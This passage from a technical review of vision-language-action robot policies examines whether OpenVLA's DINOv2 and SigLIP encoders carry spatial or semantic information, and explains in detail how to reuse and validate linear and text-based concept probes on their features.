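| Lift eggplant | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Put carrot on plate | 4 | 1 |
| Lift AAA battery | 2 | 2 |
| Take purple grapes out of pot | 3 | 3 |
| Put eggplant or red bottle into pot | 8 | 7 |
| Total of 80 | 36.5 | 32.5 |

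The success rates are 45.6% and 40.6%, with standard errors of 5.6 and 5.5 points. The paper takes the difference as a sign that DINOv2 improves the policy, though "in only some cases". But the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{5.6^2 + 5.5^2} \approx 7.8$$

points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 20. The data are compatible with DINOv2 helping a good deal, doing nothing, or doing some harm.

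The results on individual tasks are also inconclusive. Three of the four extra successes come from putting the carrot on the plate, where the fused policy succeeded four times and the other policy once. Two equally good policies, each with a 25% chance of success per trial, would differ by at least three successes about 19% of the time.

With 80 trials per policy, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points, far more than the 5 points observed. In the same appendix, the released OpenVLA, which was trained on many robot datasets, clearly outperformed OpenVLA-Bridge on these tasks, scoring 76.3%, about 31 points higher.

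Even a precise estimate would not show how much the released OpenVLA relies on DINOv2. Its training scenes were far more varied than those of the two policies in this comparison, which may have changed how much it relies on each encoder.

### Freezing DINOv2 or SigLIP

*OpenVLA* reports that freezing both encoders while adapting the finished policy to a new robot arm lowered overall success. The whole loss came from familiar conditions, where full fine-tuning scored 18.5 out of 22 and the policy with frozen encoders scored 10. With unfamiliar objects, full fine-tuning scored 4.5 out of 11 and the policy with frozen encoders scored 5.5. Eleven trials are very few, but the pattern makes sense if frozen features fit the new setup less well but also overfit less.

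Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, froze DINOv2 and SigLIP separately in small policies that, like OpenVLA, combine the two encoders. They used two simulated benchmarks, testing MiniVLA-OFT, which has a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, in SimplerEnv and VLA-Adapter in LIBERO, a set of household manipulation tasks. Each policy started from a vision-language model and learned only from its benchmark's own training tasks. "Unfamiliar" in the table refers to out-of-distribution tests, which are new surroundings and new objects in SimplerEnv, and four sets of tasks outside LIBERO-90, the training set, in LIBERO.

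| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89.0% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| Both encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| Early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91.0% | 4.5% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
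| Encoders and language layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that preserving DINOv2 matters more than preserving SigLIP, and put the advantage in unfamiliar conditions at roughly 5%. The paper's tables show a smaller advantage, of 3.9 points in SimplerEnv and 2.0 in LIBERO. The SimplerEnv figure may be too high, because a plain average of the paper's three unfamiliar categories gives 31.8% for frozen DINOv2 and 29.1% for frozen SigLIP, a gap of 2.7 points. In LIBERO, frozen DINOv2 had 12 successes and frozen SigLIP had 4, in 400 trials each.

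The difference is bigger on familiar LIBERO tasks. Freezing DINOv2 raised success from 83% to 89%, while freezing SigLIP lowered it to 73%. This supports the idea that SigLIP has more to learn from robot data than DINOv2, at least in VLA-Adapter.

The SimplerEnv results are harder to interpret. In unfamiliar conditions, freezing both encoders worked only about half as well as freezing one, though it should have worked at least as well if preserved features explained the gains. Scores on individual tasks also varied widely. Putting an eggplant in a basket succeeded 42% of the time with DINOv2 frozen and 90% with SigLIP frozen, while the rates for putting a spoon on a towel were 42% and 12%. The table gives one score per configuration and no error bars, so chance variation between training runs may account for some of these differences.

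Freezing the wrong part of a model can ruin a policy, and which part is wrong depends on the benchmark. Freezing the early language layers made the policy fail every familiar task in SimplerEnv but gave the best result on unfamiliar tasks in LIBERO. In one LIBERO example, where the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, the policy with frozen vision encoders could grasp the bowl but not place it accurately. Huang and colleagues attribute this to impaired depth reasoning, but that explanation fits poorly with their expectation that a preserved DINOv2 supplies depth information.

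Their own method, also called MAPS, constrains the weights without freezing them. When a training step would pull a layer away from its pretrained weights in a way the gradient test flags as harmful, the method moves the weights part of the way back. The strength of this correction for layer $k$ of $K$ is

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)$$

The layers run from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the language model, so DINOv2 gets the strongest correction and the last language layer gets none. In unfamiliar SimplerEnv conditions, MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT from 8.9% to 35.8%, only slightly above the 33.6% from freezing DINOv2 alone. It raised OpenVLA-OFT from 8.7% to 17.1%. The paper compares constant, cosine and linear schedules, but not one that protects SigLIP more than DINOv2, so it doesn't establish that this order is the right one.

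MAPS has a practical advantage for someone with a tool built for public DINOv2. Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2's weights moved least in training.

### Replacing the encoder of a finished policy

*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) keeps the policy fixed and changes the encoder, using SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion). Both policies normally have a single SigLIP encoder, and the experiments replace it with another single encoder, not a fused pair.

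A frozen new encoder replaces the original and processes the image. Average pooling then reduces its output to the number of tokens the policy requires, and a linear projector maps each normalised token to the required length. Only this projection stage is trained, for 2,000 steps, while the language model and the part that generates actions stay frozen.

Zeng and She tried SigLIP, the small DINOv2 model and two compact encoders, FastViT and RepViT. They tested them on two LIBERO suites, one that varies the layout of the scene and one that varies the objects. With three random seeds for SigLIP and DINOv2 and two for the others, this made 40 runs. The score is the average squared difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, so lower is better:

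| Policy and suite | SigLIP | DINOv2-small | FastViT | RepViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, spatial | 0.0706 | 0.0734 | 0.0929 | 0.1557 |
| SmolVLA, object | 0.0628 | 0.0675 | 0.0794 | 0.1351 |
| π0.5, spatial | 0.0267 | 0.0256 | 0.0283 | 0.0459 |
| π0.5, object | 0.0215 | 0.0217 | 0.0221 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was the best encoder on SmolVLA in both suites and with every seed. On π0.5, DINOv2 beat SigLIP by about 4% in the spatial suite, but with one of the three seeds they differed by only 0.00001. The two nearly tied in the object suite, where the better one changed with the seed. RepViT came last in every case. So a test on a small policy may rule out a poor encoder, but it can't reliably identify the best one for a larger policy.

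The connection between encoder and policy had a much larger effect than the choice between SigLIP and DINOv2. Zeng and She checked this by sending each policy's original encoder through the new pooling and projector. The error rose by 45–56% on SmolVLA and fell by 50–52% on π0.5. On π0.5, the original SigLIP encoder with the new connection had an error of 0.0215 on the spatial suite and 0.0180 on the object suite, lower than the average for any replacement. Without this control, replacing π0.5's encoder would have appeared to improve the policy by more than 40%.

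The encoders also differ in size (the SigLIP replacement has 93 million parameters and DINOv2-small has 22 million), and on SmolVLA the ranking follows size exactly. All received images with the policy's own normalisation, which may put DINOv2 at a disadvantage. The ranking could also change if the encoders were free to adapt. In a small extra test on π0.5's spatial suite, SigLIP with a light trainable adapter reached 0.0238, slightly better than frozen DINOv2 with the same seed (0.0243). Zeng and She didn't test DINOv2 with an adapter.

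The scores come from recorded demonstrations, and no policy was tested on completing a task. The released policies are set up for a different robot from the one in LIBERO, so their success rate there would be near zero with any encoder. As with masking, a smaller error on recorded frames needn't mean more completed tasks.

### Does DINOv2 supply space and SigLIP meaning?

The best support for this division is the large localization gain that Karamcheti and colleagues found, but the details suggest a narrower role for DINOv2. The gains over SigLIP were similar on RefCOCO, whose descriptions often mention position, and RefCOCO+, which describes objects by appearance only. They were 12.5 and 11.5 points with plain resizing, and 9.0 and 9.2 with letterboxing. If DINOv2 mainly helped the model understand spatial descriptions, RefCOCO should have benefited much more. DINOv2 may mainly help the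 model draw more accurate boxes, since a prediction counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one well enough.

Judging spatial relations is a different skill, and DINOv2 made little difference to it. The Visual Spatial Reasoning benchmark tests whether models can tell if statements such as "the cake is at the edge of the dining table" are true. In the main fusion comparison, nearly every model scored 51.47%, about what a model gets by always giving the more common answer, so that comparison can't show whether DINOv2 helps. Later models with Llama 2 did better, with 65.14% for SigLIP alone, 66.28% for SigLIP with DINOv2, and 66.61% for CLIP alone. "The gripper is holding the cup" also describes a relation, and these scores give no reason to expect that only DINOv2 supplies the information needed to judge it.

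DINOv2 wasn't good at localization by itself either. At 224 pixels, it scored 28.65 on RefCOCO, compared with 57.94 for SigLIP and 43.24 for an encoder trained to classify images. The task requires identifying the object a phrase describes before drawing a box around it, so DINOv2's spatial detail may become useful only when another encoder helps identify the object. But how a model uses DINOv2's features also matters. When Jiang and colleagues merged several DINOv2 layers in their COMM experiments, DINOv2 alone located described objects slightly better than CLIP.

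In the robot results, the clearest sign that DINOv2 and SigLIP contribute differently comes from Huang and colleagues' SimplerEnv tests with unfamiliar objects. With new objects from known categories, the policy with DINOv2 frozen succeeded in 51.3% of trials and the one with SigLIP frozen in 35.3%. With entirely new categories, the DINOv2-frozen policy succeeded in only 11.3% and the SigLIP-frozen policy in 22.7%. We would expect preserved SigLIP features to help most with kinds of object that were absent from the robot data. The result is suggestive but needs repeating with several training runs.

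The spatial suites in LIBERO provide no such support. Huang and colleagues' policies almost never succeeded on the unfamiliar spatial tasks, scoring 0% with DINOv2 frozen and 1% with SigLIP frozen. In Zeng and She's experiments, SigLIP beat DINOv2 on the spatial suite for SmolVLA. DINOv2 led on the suite for π0.5, but training and testing SigLIP on images with randomly shuffled pixels raised its error there by only 3.9%. Shuffling destroys the layout but keeps the colours, so DINOv2's similarly small lead may not come from spatial information.

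In a model that also uses SigLIP, DINOv2 probably helps to localize objects precisely. But the evidence doesn't justify labelling a feature "spatial" just because it comes from OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch, or looking for object categories only in SigLIP. A researcher studying the held cup should test both branches for the cup's identity and for its contact with the gripper.

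## Reusing linear probes

Moving a linear probe from a single encoder to a fused policy can be exact. Suppose a researcher has a held-cup probe for SigLIP's patch tokens, with 1152 weights $w$ and an offset $c$. For each patch, OpenVLA joins DINOv2's vector $d$ (1024 numbers) and SigLIP's vector $s$ end to end. With 1024 zeros in front of its weights, the probe fits the joined vector, and its score is

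$$(0,w)\cdot(d,s) + c = 0\cdot d + w\cdot s + c = w\cdot s + c$$

The probe's zero weights remove the DINOv2 features from the score, so it is the same as on SigLIP alone. This also works for a probe on the average of the 256 tokens, because averaging the joined vectors averages each branch separately. The zeros have to come first because DINOv2's entries come first in the joined vector, and the code won't raise an error if they are put last.

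The researcher can also move the probe past the projector's first layer, whose output is $h = W(d,s) + b$. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, the direction $v = W(W^\top W)^{-1}(0,w)$ satisfies $v\cdot(h-b) = w\cdot s$. In general, no such direction exists after the GELU that follows.

Many probes take standardised features as input, computed by subtracting a mean from each entry and dividing by a standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe and have to be reused with it, because recomputing them on robot frames gives a different probe.

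All of this assumes that the policy's SigLIP has the same weights, preprocessing and tap point as the encoder the probe came from.

### How a mismatch affects an old probe

A CLIP probe is useless on either branch of the fused encoder without a learned map between the encoders, because separately trained encoders have different axes. The code may still run without an error, since patch tokens from the large CLIP model and from DINOv2 both have 1024 entries. But the score will be little better than noise, because two unrelated directions in 1024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude.

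A probe trained on pooled image vectors can also fail without raising an error if it is applied to averaged patch tokens. In OpenVLA's SigLIP variant, the pooled vector and each patch token have 1152 entries, so the probe accepts either. But SigLIP computes the pooled vector with further learned layers, and averaging the patch tokens doesn't reproduce it.

Averaging can also hide a concept. If holding the cup raises a probe's score by 1 in eight patches around the gripper and nowhere else, the average over 256 patches rises by only 0.03. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) used the strongest patch in a region instead of the average, because most of the information about an object was in a few of its patches. They also cite earlier work that traced some of CLIP's apparent limitations to pooling.

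*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pooling on simulated traffic scenes. One task was to tell which of a truck's two blinkers was on. Probes on the average of all patches stayed near chance throughout the vision encoders. Averaging the left and right sides of the image separately and joining the two averages raised accuracy at five metres to about 85% in one model and 73% in another. These figures are corrected for chance, so 0% is guessing and 85% corresponds to 92.5% correct answers. If a probe for a held cup fails on the overall average, it is therefore worth trying again on the patches around the gripper.

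Probes for single patches could mislocate objects. Heinrich and colleagues found that in SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, the tokens at the same few patch positions in every image summarize the whole image. If SigLIP has such positions too, a cup probe could respond there even when the cup is somewhere else.

Whether a probe can be reused also depends on the layer it was fitted to. *DINOv3* (2025) compares DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and other encoders by fitting linear probes for depth and segmentation to the last layer's patch features. OpenVLA takes its features one layer earlier and before the final normalisation, so a probe from such a comparison would need at least recalibration, and possibly new weights.

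Preprocessing differences can change features substantially. *Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?*, a post on Menlo's forum, tested SigLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and CLIP on 18 photos of a robot's workspace. The test kept the pixels and weights the same but let the patches overlap, which increased their number from 256 to 961. This moved the original patches' tokens 56–84% as far as rearranging the objects on the table did. In the π0.5 policy, the same change had a much smaller effect on the features but still shifted the commanded movements by 1–2 mm per step.

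Image size also affects the patch grid. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) runs DINOv2 on 504-pixel images, which produce 1,296 patches. A probe fitted at that size may not work on OpenVLA's 224-pixel images even if the DINOv2 weights match.

Finally, the policy's encoder has often changed in training. Freezing it can hurt performance, as it did in OpenVLA's trials. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the encoder lowered a PaliGemma-based policy's score on the Simpler benchmark from 55.25 to 13.25. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) used linear probes for the ImageNet-100 object classes to test how training changes OpenVLA's features. Ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions substantially reduced the probes' accuracy, consistent with what Grover and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The researchers fitted new probes to each version of the model,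 so a probe fitted before fine-tuning and reused afterward would probably have done even worse.

But training doesn't weaken every concept equally. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on questions about which direction a set of points had moved. New probes for direction then did almost as well on the encoders as before, with a change of less than one percentage point after 1,000 training examples and about three after 10,000. This was far less training than OpenVLA's encoders received, and because the probes were new, the result doesn't show whether the old probe weights still worked.

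### Repairing a probe in four steps

A researcher with an old SigLIP probe and some labelled robot frames can work through four steps, from the cheapest repair to the most expensive:

1. Apply the padded probe unchanged.
2. Keep $w$ and refit only the scale and offset, so that the score becomes $a(w\cdot s) + c'$.
3. Fit a new probe on the SigLIP branch and another on the DINOv2 branch.
4. Fit a new probe on both branches together.

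The test frames should come from different episodes than the training frames. Neighbouring frames of a robot video are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near copies of the training frames into the test set.

The AUC is worth recording in step 1 along with the accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a random holding frame scores higher than a random not-holding frame. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a positive scale and a new offset don't change it. Step 2 will probably repair the probe if the AUC is high but the accuracy is poor, but it can't help if the AUC is near 0.5.

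Recalibration can greatly improve a probe's predictions on new kinds of images. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted probes to DINOv3 features to predict where people and animals stood in drawn scenes, then tested them on scenes with the same kind of layout in another visual style. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. Without recalibration, $R^2$ was −58.8. After they rescaled the output on half of the new images, it was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. The probes had kept some information about position, but the scale of the features had changed so much that the raw predictions were useless.

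Steps 3 and 4 need many more labels. The joint probe has 2,176 weights and an offset, so it can almost always fit up to 2,177 training frames perfectly, even with shuffled labels. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, limits this overfitting, and its strength should be chosen separately for each probe by cross-validation. With few labels, a recalibrated old probe may beat a new one simply because it has only two numbers to fit.

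| Result on held-out frames | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The old probe works unchanged | The policy's features still match along $w$ |
| It works after recalibration | The direction has survived, but the scale or offset has changed |
| Only a new SigLIP probe works | The concept is in the branch along another direction, or the old tap point or pooling was different |
| The new SigLIP probe fails and the DINOv2 probe works | At this tap point, the concept is linearly readable only from DINOv2 |
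| Both new probes work, and the joint one is no better | The branches carry much the same information about the concept |
| The joint probe is clearly better than both | The branches complement each other |
| Nothing works | The concept isn't linearly readable with this pooling, or there are too few labels |

A joint probe for a held cup can succeed without any information about which object the gripper touches. Suppose SigLIP's features indicate that there is a cup in the image, and DINOv2's indicate that the gripper is touching something. A linear probe can add the two signals and set its threshold so that only frames with both count as holding the cup. It would then also classify a frame as "holding" when the gripper has a bowl and the cup is on the table. The test set needs frames like this, because the probe can otherwise score perfectly.

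### Why a joint probe's weights don't locate a concept

Comparing the sizes of the joint probe's weights on the two branches can't replace step 3, because if both branches carry the concept, many different sets of weights give the same score. For example, suppose that one DINOv2 entry and one SigLIP entry both equal the concept's value, $z$. Weights of 1 and 0 on these entries recover $z$ perfectly, and so do 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5.

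When both branches encode the same quantity $z$, many combinations of probe weights recover it equally well. The penalty on large weights then leads the probe to rely more on the branch with larger values. If the DINOv2 entry is $10z$ and the SigLIP entry is $z$, the smallest weights that recover $z$ are 10/101 for DINOv2 and 1/101 for SigLIP. DINOv2 then supplies 99% of the score, although either branch could have supplied all of it. Standardising the features removes this bias, but many combinations of weights would still recover $z$ equally well.

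A branch can even have a large weight without carrying the concept. Suppose the DINOv2 entry is $z + n$, where $n$ is scene brightness, which is unrelated to $z$, and the SigLIP entry is $n$. The best joint probe has weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting the brightness leaves $z$. A probe on SigLIP alone would do no better than guessing. The separate probes in step 3 test whether each branch carries the concept, but not whether the policy uses it.

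### What probes find in each encoder

The usual division between DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for meaning is less clear in tests on the encoders alone than in papers such as *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025).

Gazak and colleagues used images without any objects to recognise. Each shows a set of blue points and a red copy that the program has shifted, rotated or scaled, and a linear probe has to classify the direction of the change. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer and reported the best one:

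| Encoder | Direction of change | Size of change ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-large | 85.4% (layer 16) | 0.86 (layer 20) |
| SigLIP-large | 85.4% (layer 11) | 0.89 (layer 14) |

CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and the So400m SigLIP model from LLaVA-OneVision also reached 83–85% for direction, so neither training with captions nor training without them gave a clear advantage. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely by kind of change. Probes got 97–100% of shifts and changes of scale right, but only 57–78% of rotations.

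These scores come from the best layers, which are mostly in the middle of the network, while OpenVLA takes features from near the end. Picking the best of many layers also inflates the scores slightly. Results for points on a plain background are weak evidence about a cluttered table. But SigLIP could not have matched DINOv2 here without some usable spatial information.

DINOv2 contains information about depth. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) summarises two studies that found some information about three-dimensional structure in DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, although neither model was trained with 3D labels.

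Whether DINOv2 does better than V-JEPA, a video encoder, depends on which property is probed. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), probes estimated depth with an error of 0.534 from DINOv2 and 0.613 from V-JEPA. For the positions of points in space, V-JEPA did better, with an error of 1.576 against DINOv2's 2.814. A smaller probe raised the depth errors to 0.623 for DINOv2 and 0.657 for V-JEPA, which cut DINOv2's lead by more than half. This test of probe size included no contrastive encoder, so it can't show whether depth is harder to read from SigLIP.

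The layout of the patch features gives some support to the usual division. When Heinrich and colleagues mapped the features to colours, DINOv3's formed smooth regions that followed the parts of objects, while SigLIP 2's looked noisy and fragmented. A DINO model may therefore be better for locating something patch by patch, even if both kinds of encoder represent the direction of a shift somewhere in their features.

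Driving experiments add evidence on contrastive encoders in more realistic scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues used a simulator to make images that differ in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way a bicycle faces. They probed six small vision-language models that used SigLIP 2, InternViT or QwenViT as the encoder, and none that used DINOv2.

Probes could detect a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly from the middle and late encoder layers at distances up to 20 metres, and less well beyond that. Orientation was much harder to detect. Even with separate averages for the left and right of the image, probes could detect a pedestrian's direction only partly, at five metres and in the middle layers. Training a model for spatial reasoning or driving didn't change this pattern much.

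Orientation was the weak point in both sets of experiments, which is a concern for robots that have to turn the gripper to match an object. The simulator method would work well for testing whether a probe can detect a held cup, because it could produce pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the cup is between the fingers or just behind them. The probe then couldn't succeed by recognising the cup, the table or the pose of the arm.

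### Controls for a successful probe

High accuracy on held-out frames doesn't by itself show that an encoder learned the concept. An untrained network with random weights also computes many different nonlinear functions of the image, and with enough of them a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen and colleagues measured how well probes on trained and untrained encoders predicted positions in their drawn scenes:

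| Features | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (base size) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| CLIP (base size) | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Raw pixels, 32 by 32 | 0.995 | – |

Training clearly improved the score, but random weights alone gave more than half of it. Probing the pixels directly worked better than probing either encoder, so a probe can find the positions in these scenes without learned vision.

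For OpenVLA, the random-weight control is to build both encoders with the same architecture but random weights, run the same frames through them and fit the same probes. The control's probes need their own penalty strength. An untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33 with one fixed penalty and 0.66 when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation. Using the trained encoder's penalty for both would have greatly overstated the effect of training.

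The pixel baseline is easy to add. The researcher shrinks each camera image to 32 by 32 pixels and fits a probe to the 3,072 colour values. This probe may do surprisingly well on robot data, because frames where the gripper holds the cup tend to come late in an episode, with the arm in a typical pose. If it does as well as the SigLIP probe, the test set is too easy for the researcher to learn anything about SigLIP from it.

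Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression backwards. Instead of predicting the positions $z$ from the features $f$, they predicted the features from the positions:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - W_{\text{rev}}z - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

The positions accounted for a share of 0.22 of all variation in DINOv2's features and 0.17 in CLIP's, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for random weights. These shares are much larger than chance would produce, but most of the variation came from something else. A single yes-or-no concept, such as whether the cup is held, will account for a small share in any encoder, so only the comparison with random weights is informative. Even that comparison isn't always reliable, because untrained networks had higher values than trained ones on some very simple images.

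The hardest control is transfer to new conditions. When the drawn scenes changed style, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.34 for DINOv2 and 0.07 for its untrained version. For CLIP it was also 0.34, but the untrained CLIP reached 0.31, so CLIP's training contributed very little to the transfer. Transfer to real images can work better. Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes for the presence and number of pedestrians entirely on simulated scenes, and found that in most cases they worked very well on real street photos.

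For a robot, the camera position is probably the most important condition to vary. In the 18-photo test from *Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?*, moving the camera changed the patch tokens more than rearranging the objects did. The average cosine distance for SigLIP was 0.61 when the camera moved and 0.46 when the objects did, and for DINOv2 it was 0.57 and 0.31. A reply to the post notes that a camera move changes what every patch shows, while moving four objects mainly affects the patches near them, so the comparison doesn't prove that viewpoint dominates the features. But training a probe with one fixed camera doesn't expose it to changes of this size.

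Another useful test is to try the probe on new combinations of familiar things. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examined encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Encoders whose features had a more linear structure tended to do better on combinations missing from the probe's training data, except where nearly all encoders scored close to the maximum. For the held cup, one could train the probe on a red cup in the gripper and a blue cup on the table, then test it with the colours reversed. If the probe has learned colour instead of contact, it will misclassify nearly every frame.

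## Reusing text-based concept probes

Text-based probes are attractive for robot data, where labels are scarce, because they need only a phrase for each new concept, while linear probes need labelled frames. But text-based probes depend on image features being aligned with text, and neither branch of OpenVLA has this alignment at the point where features are extracted. Most of the work in reusing such a probe is restoring that alignment.

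### From a phrase to a concept vector

A text-based concept probe uses the text encoder's output $t$ for a phrase as the concept vector, as in CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The concept's score for an image is the cosine similarity between $t$ and the image vector $v$. The wording of the phrase affects $t$, so researchers usually put the concept into several templates, such as "a photo of a {}", and average the resulting vectors.

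SpLiCE, a method from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, uses thousands of these vectors at once. It rewrites a CLIP image vector $z$ as a sum of a few words:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the text vectors of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most weights $w$ at zero, so an image typically gets 5 to 20 words. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) instead learns one matrix that converts image vectors and class names into scores for named concepts.

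SpLiCE's sums classify images almost as well as the original CLIP vectors, but their cosine similarity to those vectors is often no better than with a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is non-semantic, a category in which they include camera orientation and lighting. For a robot, camera orientation is hardly noise. (Some of it does have a name, since one of their images came out with the phrase "macro shot".)

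Text can also describe parts of the encoder. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) breaks CLIP's image vector into contributions from individual layers. This is possible because each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. The contributions of the attention layers split further by attention head (a parallel unit within a layer) and by image patch. All these contributions lie in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan searches a pool of descriptions for the one along which the head's output varies most, removes that direction, and repeats the search. Some heads were found to specialise in shapes, counting or locations.

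They tested these labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Removing the attention heads tied to the background raised CLIP's accuracy on the group of images it classified worst from 48% to 73%, so the labels had some predictive value.

### Where the alignment breaks in OpenVLA

The DINOv2 branch has no text encoder of its own. Text vectors from the common base-size CLIP model are an obvious mismatch for it, because they have 512 entries and DINOv2's patch tokens have 1024.

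Mistakes are easier to miss with the SigLIP branch. Its text vectors and patch tokens both have 1152 entries, so code that compares them runs without an error. But the text vectors match only the pooled image vector, which OpenVLA never computes. SigLIP produces that vector with a learned query that attends to the patch tokens from the last layer and combines them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes the same pooling in SigLIP 2.

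*ProtoLIP* (2026) measured how well raw patch tokens match text in another SigLIP variant. It averaged the eight highest patch-text similarities for each image and got an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. FLAIR, another image-text model, reached 0.782 on the same 400 image-text pairs. With ProtoLIP's own patch-pooling method, the SigLIP variant reached 0.880, so its tokens evidently contained usable information that direct comparison with text missed. OpenVLA's SigLIP is a different model, but there is no reason to expect its raw tokens to match text.

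For the SigLIP branch, a researcher can complete the computation that OpenVLA leaves out by passing the policy's patch tokens through the public SigLIP's last layer, final normalisation and pooling head, then comparing the result with the phrase's text embedding. Robot training changed the earlier layers but did not train the last layer and pooling head to match, because OpenVLA doesn't use their output. The scores therefore need to be compared with those from the public encoder on the same frames.

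One vector for the whole image may be too coarse to probe for a held cup. *TextRegion* (2025) restricts the pooling query to the patches of one region, which gives a text-aligned vector for that region. For the held cup, the region could be the patches around the gripper. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* does the same for a single patch by giving it all of the query's attention.

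### A linear map into CLIP's space

The DINOv2 branch needs a translation into a space that has text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map is often enough. They run the same images through an encoder $f$ and CLIP's image encoder $v$, and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W f(x_i)+b-v(x_i)\rVert^2$$

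This requires no labels or captions. The images came from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. In a test that targeted another image encoder instead of CLIP, about a fifth of those images (roughly 250,000) was enough.

The map also turns any phrase into a linear probe. Before the rescaling in the cosine, the phrase's score is

$$t\cdot(Wf+b) = (W^\top t)\cdot f + t\cdot b$$

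For OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch, $W^\top t$ is a list of 1024 probe weights that a researcher gets without a single labelled robot frame.

With this method, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy on ImageNet photos in 17 broad categories, such as turtles and lizards, where guessing gives about 6%. Most encoders recognised plain patches of colour better than the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors. But they barely beat chance on digits, where CLIP also struggled. The tests included the original DINO but not DINOv2, and none of the tasks involved a relation such as contact.

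Moayeri and colleagues also tried fitting the map directly to classify ImageNet photos with CLIP's text vectors. This raised accuracy by about 5 points on related tasks but lowered it by about 11 on unrelated ones. The regression above is therefore the better choice for robot concepts, which ImageNet's class names don't cover. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same regression-based map to explain image classifiers in words.

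In OpenVLA, the map has to start from the policy's own DINOv2 branch at its tap point, for example from the average of the 256 patch tokens. It makes sense to fit a separate map for SigLIP, because a single map from the joined vector could predict CLIP's vector mostly from SigLIP's features, and a phrase's score would then reveal little about DINOv2. The maps can be fitted on ImageNet photos, which are easy to get, but adding unlabelled robot frames should make them more reliable on the images the policy sees.

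### Describing the parts of DINOv2

Text-To-Concept translates an encoder's final vector as a whole. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the text-based decomposition to encoders without text. Its first algorithm, RepDecompose, works backwards from the output through the network's operations and splits every sum until it reaches a nonlinear step. This yields contributions $c_i$ from individual attention heads and layers, which add up to the encoder's output.

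The second algorithm, CompAlign, fits one linear map $M_i$ for each contribution. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i M_i c_i,\; v\Big)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert M_i^\top M_i-I\rVert_F$$

The first term brings the translated sum close to CLIP's image vector $v$. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without the second term, a map could shrink the direction in which a head varies most and enlarge one in which it varies little, so the head would get the wrong description.

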